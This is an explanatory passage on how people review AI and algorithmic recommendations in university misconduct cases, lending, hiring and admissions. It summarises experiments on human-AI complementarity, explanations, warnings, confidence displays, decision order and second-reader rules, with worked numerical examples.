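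In *Catching the wrong students*, Aformeziem proposes that British universities suspend the use of detectors as primary evidence until someone independent has validated them. He and the Mount Royal group would put more effort into staged drafts and oral examinations. Those methods take staff time too, but they would apply to every student, not only those under suspicion.

### The records that would settle it

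Universities publish too little about their cases to show which side is right. Imperial College London's *Academic misconduct cases involving the use of AI* is more open than most and lists 12 proven and 2 unproven cases for 2024/25. But it omits what evidence the panels had and how many essays raised suspicion but never led to a case.

A more useful table would show how many essays the software checked, how many it flagged, how many cases markers dropped, how many panels upheld, and how many students won on appeal. For each group of cases, it would also list the evidence other than the score. Separate figures for second-language and disabled students would show whether accusations against them fail more often. Universities could pool their figures, since a dozen cases at one university are too few to compare and might identify someone.

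A university could estimate the detector's false positive rate by running it on essays that students wrote under supervision without access to AI. Case records can't supply this rate, because a panel's finding doesn't prove who wrote an essay. To have a good chance of detecting a difference between a rate of 1 per cent in one group and 2 per cent in the other, the university would need about 2,300 essays from native speakers and as many from other students.

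Melbourne could then test whether the score helps investigators. Integrity officers would examine drafts and version histories for a random sample of flagged and unflagged essays, without knowing which were which. If they found strong evidence of forbidden AI use in 60 per cent of the flagged essays and 5 per cent of the others, Melbourne would have good reason to keep using scores to choose which essays to investigate. If the figures were 15 and 10 per cent, most investigations prompted by a score would put students through the process without finding strong evidence, and the score would be little better than choosing essays at random.

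## The case for changing how the reviewer works, and what tests of it show

Drafts and version histories help a marker because they give her information the detector lacks. Supporters of a fourth view of human review want to design the reviewer's whole job around such differences. They accept that reviewers often fail, but they blame the way institutions set up the work. A loan officer who can only agree with a score or override it is redoing the software's job. If she found out why an applicant missed payments, and the software used her answer along with the credit file, each would supply something the other lacks. Researchers call it complementarity, or synergy, when the person and the software together decide better than either would alone.

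### The average result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results on different scales, it uses Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results, slightly adjusted for small samples. If people average 70 points alone and 75 with software, and the standard deviation is 10, g is about 0.5.

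People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The gap with the better of the two was slightly larger (g = −0.27) in tasks with a choice between fixed options, which is the kind of choice reviewers usually make. Recruiters who choose better with software than without it may therefore still choose no better than the software would alone.

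When people alone did better than the AI alone, the two together did better than either (g = 0.46), but when the AI did better than people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). The review illustrates this with two tasks from one set of experiments, in which the AI was equally accurate on both.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73 per cent | 55 per cent | 69 per cent |
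| Classifying pictures of birds | 73 per cent | 81 per cent | 90 per cent |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated their review for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they had AI agents find and read the papers, and checked samples of 30 at each stage themselves. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the much smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The review leaves out simple predictive models, so it provides no direct evidence about credit scorecards.

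The average loss is less certain than these figures suggest. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 review found no overall effect among its studies from 2022 and 2023. Nearly all the experiments in that review also used the arrangement that supporters of complementarity want to change, in which a person sees the AI's answer and then makes the final decision. Only three gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. The average effect in those three was positive (g = 0.22), but three experiments are too few to rule out chance. The 2026 review also found better results where people and AI divided the work, though those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways.

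An examiner with a text-matching report already works like this. The software finds matching passages, and she judges whether the student has cited them properly. A lender would divide the work similarly if its officers recorded soft information for a model to weigh.

### What has to happen in each disagreement

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out when a pair can beat both of its members. Suppose the reviewer never changes an answer on which she and the software agree. Only their disagreements then matter, and two conditions have to hold:

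- She overrides more wrong recommendations than right ones. Otherwise the software would do better alone.
- She gives up more wrong answers of her own than right ones. Otherwise she would do better alone.

The first condition is about whether overrides correct more errors than they introduce. The second, which is easy to forget, is that the reviewer must be willing to follow good advice, because the advice has no benefit if the reviewer never does.

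The table above gives a rough idea of how well people met these conditions. If their errors were unrelated to the AI's, they would have disagreed with it on about 36 per cent of the bird pictures. To be right 90 per cent of the time overall, they must have settled about 86 per cent of those disagreements correctly, compared with 61 per cent if they had always trusted themselves. On the same assumption, they would have disagreed with the AI on about 48 per cent of the hotel reviews and settled 60 per cent of those disagreements correctly, compared with 69 per cent if they had always trusted the AI.

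In an analysis of seven clinical cases, Campagner and colleagues found what they call a dominance trap, in which a person may stop correcting software that is much more accurate than they are. They also found that a person and software together can outperform either alone, despite some automation bias, as long as the two tend to make mistakes on different cases. A bank can encourage this by giving its officers information that the scorecard doesn't have, whereas asking them to distrust the score doesn't change which applicants they misjudge.

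### Explanations

An explanation shows the reviewer which facts counted for or against someone, so that she can check them. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl tested whether people use explanations this way. Participants guessed people's occupations from short biographies, after seeing an AI recommendation with the words behind it highlighted. They overrode more of the recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes when the highlighted words were about gender, but tended to accept such recommendations, including wrong ones, when the words looked relevant to the job. Neither kind of explanation helped them tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

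More overrides can therefore look like better oversight when they aren't. Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's ability to recognise wrong recommendations from her general willingness to override. If *H* is the share of wrong recommendations she overrides, *F* is the share of right ones she overrides, and *Z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, then

ability: *d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

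reluctance to override: *c* = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)].

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses these two measures to compare ways of presenting AI help, from a recommendation alone to evidence without a recommendation.

Suppose a bank's reviewer sees 1,000 recommendations, of which 150 are wrong. She overrides 30 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the right ones, fixing 45 errors and creating 85. The bank then adds explanations that make her more suspicious, and she overrides 50 per cent of the wrong ones and 22 per cent of the right ones, fixing 75 errors and creating 187. Her *d′* has hardly changed (0.76 before and 0.77 after), while *c* has fallen from 0.90 to 0.39. The explanations have made her more willing to override but not much better at choosing when, and the bank's wrong decisions have risen from 190 to 262.

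In the 2024 review, explanations made no significant difference on average. In the 2026 review, AI improved people's performance more when it came with explanations, but this could be because the explanations persuaded people to follow good advice. In Wang, Zhang and Lu's lending experiment, the rationale helped only well-informed evaluators, so a bank that wants to add explanations should probably first make sure its officers have something to check them against.

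### Warnings and responsibility

An easier change is to tell reviewers that the software makes mistakes, or that they themselves are responsible for the result. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested both messages in a hiring exercise at the University of Graz. The 93 participants were mostly psychology and business students. They used a software dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, with up to ten minutes per job.

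The researchers planted three errors in each task. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it didn't recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these errors only by opening the pages on each applicant's background.

One group received basic instructions. A second also read that similar systems had made errors and that participants should check all the relevant information. A third read that the law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to justify it. Within each group, some participants saw a single matching score for each applicant, and others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality.

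| | Basic instructions | Error warning | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first task | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Correct applicants chosen, first task (of 5) | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct applicants chosen, second task (of 5) | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Participants' rating of their own decisions (of 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning made people check more on at least some measures and feel more satisfied with their decisions, but it didn't significantly improve those decisions. Telling people that they were responsible had no significant effect on checking or decision quality. Participants who saw separate ratings spent longer on the opening page than those who saw a single score, but they didn't check more elsewhere or choose better applicants.

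The abstract nevertheless recommends warnings and less aggregated data as ways to improve decisions. That recommendation relies on a correlation among participants between opening more pages and choosing more suitable applicants. But conscientious people may do both, so making everyone open more pages might not help.

The warning may also have led people to check the wrong material. In the second task, checking increased most clearly for the transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot about their personality, which couldn't reveal the planted errors. With a warning such as "this software often misses foreign degrees", a recruiter would know where to look, but Kupfer and colleagues didn't test a warning of this kind.

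The experiment could have missed a real benefit from warnings. Every group averaged more than four correct applicants out of five, which left little room to improve. Each group also had only about 30 people, and researchers would need about 120 to have a good chance of detecting the difference of 0.29 applicants in the first task, if it is real. People in the responsibility group never had to justify their choices, and a recruiter who has had to defend a decision to her manager may react differently.

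### Showing how sure the software is

Displaying software's confidence in each recommendation could help reviewers choose which ones to check, but only if its confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested this with AI systems that were each right 66 per cent of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. It measured this separation by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means the confidence is useless for telling them apart, and an AUC of 1 means it separates them perfectly.

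People working with the AI were more likely to be more accurate than either they or the AI were alone when the AUC was higher. For each 0.1 increase in AUC, their accuracy with the AI rose by about two percentage points relative to the more accurate of the two alone. Some systems report high confidence in wrong answers, which may help explain why displaying confidence made no significant difference on average in the 2024 review. Before showing officers a confidence figure, a lender should check that its model is wrong more often when its confidence is low.

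*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a large field experiment in college admissions that is less relevant here than its title suggests. It took place at a selective American university that received 19,545 applications in one admissions round. The researchers built two similarly accurate models that estimated an applicant's chance of admission as a score from 1 to 10. The models gave different scores to 73 per cent of applicants. For each application, the researchers chose at random which model's score the admissions officers saw.

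The experiment tests whether the admission decision depends on which model's score the officers happened to see. It doesn't test the effect of showing uncertainty, because the officers saw a single score and no sign that another model disagreed. Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4 per cent of those shown with the higher score and 4.0 per cent of those shown with the lower one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

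This is only partly reassuring. The data rule out an average effect of much more than one percentage point, but one point would still matter a good deal to applicants when only about 4 per cent get in. Lee and colleagues also can't tell whether officers ignored the score or used it while disregarding small differences. The university had presented the score as a rough guide to which files to read first, and the officers had recommendation letters that the models lacked. Both may have limited the score's influence, but the researchers didn't vary either. They could test the effect of displaying uncertainty in the same setting by showing some officers both scores.

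### Deciding before seeing the score

A reviewer who sees the recommendation first may look for reasons to agree with it. If she records her own view before seeing it, she has to read the file, and she is less likely to repeat the software's mistakes. The institution also learns something from her agreement, because she reached her view without the recommendation. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) used this order in a workplace experiment because nobody can tell whether a recommendation influenced a worker who saw it before agreeing with it.

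Recording a view doesn't stop people from changing it. Researchers measure how far they move with the weight of advice:

(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts in pathology, a field fairly different from lending or hiring, gave estimates with and without AI advice. They gave the advice an average weight of 0.51, so an expert whose own estimate was 40 per cent would typically have moved to about 50 after seeing advice of 60. They relied on the advice more when they were short of time.

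An expert who moves halfway towards the software's estimate isn't necessarily biased. If the two are about equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, averaging their estimates reduces the typical error by about 29 per cent. Moving halfway becomes a problem when the expert moves just as far towards bad advice as towards good advice. Yes-or-no decisions also can't be averaged, so a loan officer who disagrees with the software has to choose between its recommendation and their own judgement.

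Some evidence on timing comes from hiring. According to Kupfer and colleagues, a 2021 experiment by Langer and others found that when people received software support affected how satisfied they were with their selection and how capable they felt. Those feelings may not reflect better decisions, since the warned students in Graz also felt better without choosing better. In lending, Wang, Zhang and Lu asked every evaluator to decide before seeing the recommendation, so their experiment can't show what effect the order had. For marking, Mount Royal's advice to read an essay before looking at its AI-writing score is a sensible precaution, but a university would have to assign markers to each order at random to find out how much it helps.

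### Caseloads, feedback and second readers

Institutions can also change reviewers' working conditions. Most of the changes below are proposals with some indirect support, because the experiments above tested individual reviewers over short periods.

If experts lean more on advice when they are short of time, a recruiter with half a minute for each CV probably does too, which is a reason to limit caseloads. The pathology result doesn't show how many cases are too many. An employer could find out by randomly giving some recruiters half the usual number of files, including some with planted errors, and seeing whether they caught more of the errors.

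Feedback should help reviewers learn when to trust themselves. But a loan officer normally sees outcomes only for the loans she approved, so she may learn only to refuse more people. An employer that interviews a sample of low-ranked applicants would at least have some wrong rejections to show its recruiters.

A second reader can improve decisions or make them worse, depending on who makes the final decision. Suppose 150 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and each reader would independently override 40 per cent of the wrong ones and 6 per cent of the right ones.

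| Rule | Errors fixed | Errors created | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader decides | 60 | 51 | +9 |
| Either reader can override | 96 | 99 | −3 |
| Both must agree to override | 24 | 3 | +21 |

If all errors count equally, a bank should require both readers to agree before overriding a recommendation, even though this catches the fewest mistakes. This adds little work, because the second reader needs to see only the 111 cases that the first wanted to override. A university that thinks it ten times as bad to punish an innocent student as to miss a guilty one should let either reader drop a flag. In practice, two readers who see the same score will often make the same mistakes, so both rules would change the results less than the table shows.

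A field study of child-protection staff offers some support for requiring approval for overrides. Lee and colleagues describe research by De-Arteaga and others on a hotline where staff needed a supervisor's permission to override the risk score. Staff were still less likely to follow the displayed score when it was wrong. The study didn't compare this rule with another, so it shows that staff can make good overrides when approval is required, but not that the requirement improved their decisions.

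Institutions also need to check who benefits from overrides. In one study that Lee and colleagues cite, the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent gap between the rates at which Black and White children were selected for investigation, and child-protection staff reduced it to 9 per cent. In Kentucky, by contrast, judges replaced recommended bail terms with harsher ones more often for Black defendants than for similar White defendants. A bank that only counted overrides would miss patterns like these. It could compare overrides for applicants with similar scores and ask a second analyst to examine the reasons for a random sample of overrides.

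### Routine and cost

Even measures that work in an experiment may stop working once they become routine. A recruiter may read an error warning carefully at first and later click past it. The students in Graz saw their warning once and did two tasks, so they had no time to get used to it. Reviewers can also come to rely on algorithms less. Lee and colleagues cite research on judges in Virginia, who used risk scores less over time. An employer would need to test its recruiters again after several months.

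Participants in experiments may also have different motives from people at work. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 experiments in which online workers made decisions with AI, and found that researchers often didn't explain how they chose payments and that many offered no bonus for good decisions. Someone who earns the same whatever she decides has little reason to spend longer on a file, so a useful explanation could look worthless in an experiment. A loan officer with a monthly target, on the other hand, might ignore a measure that worked well in experiments.

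The harder objection is that careful review takes time, and institutions often buy the software to save time. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications, and an officer needs 20 minutes to form her own view of one or five minutes to look over a recommendation. Looking over every recommendation would take about 833 hours, while forming a view of every application would take about 3,333.

The bank could instead let the software decide all but the 1,500 applications closest to the cut-off, where it is least certain. Careful review of those would take 500 hours, and careful review of 300 others, chosen at random, would take another 100. The total of 600 hours is less than a quick glance at every application would take, and the officers would be working where they are most likely to help. But the other 8,500 applicants would mostly receive automated decisions, so a bank in the EU would have to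 satisfy Article 22.
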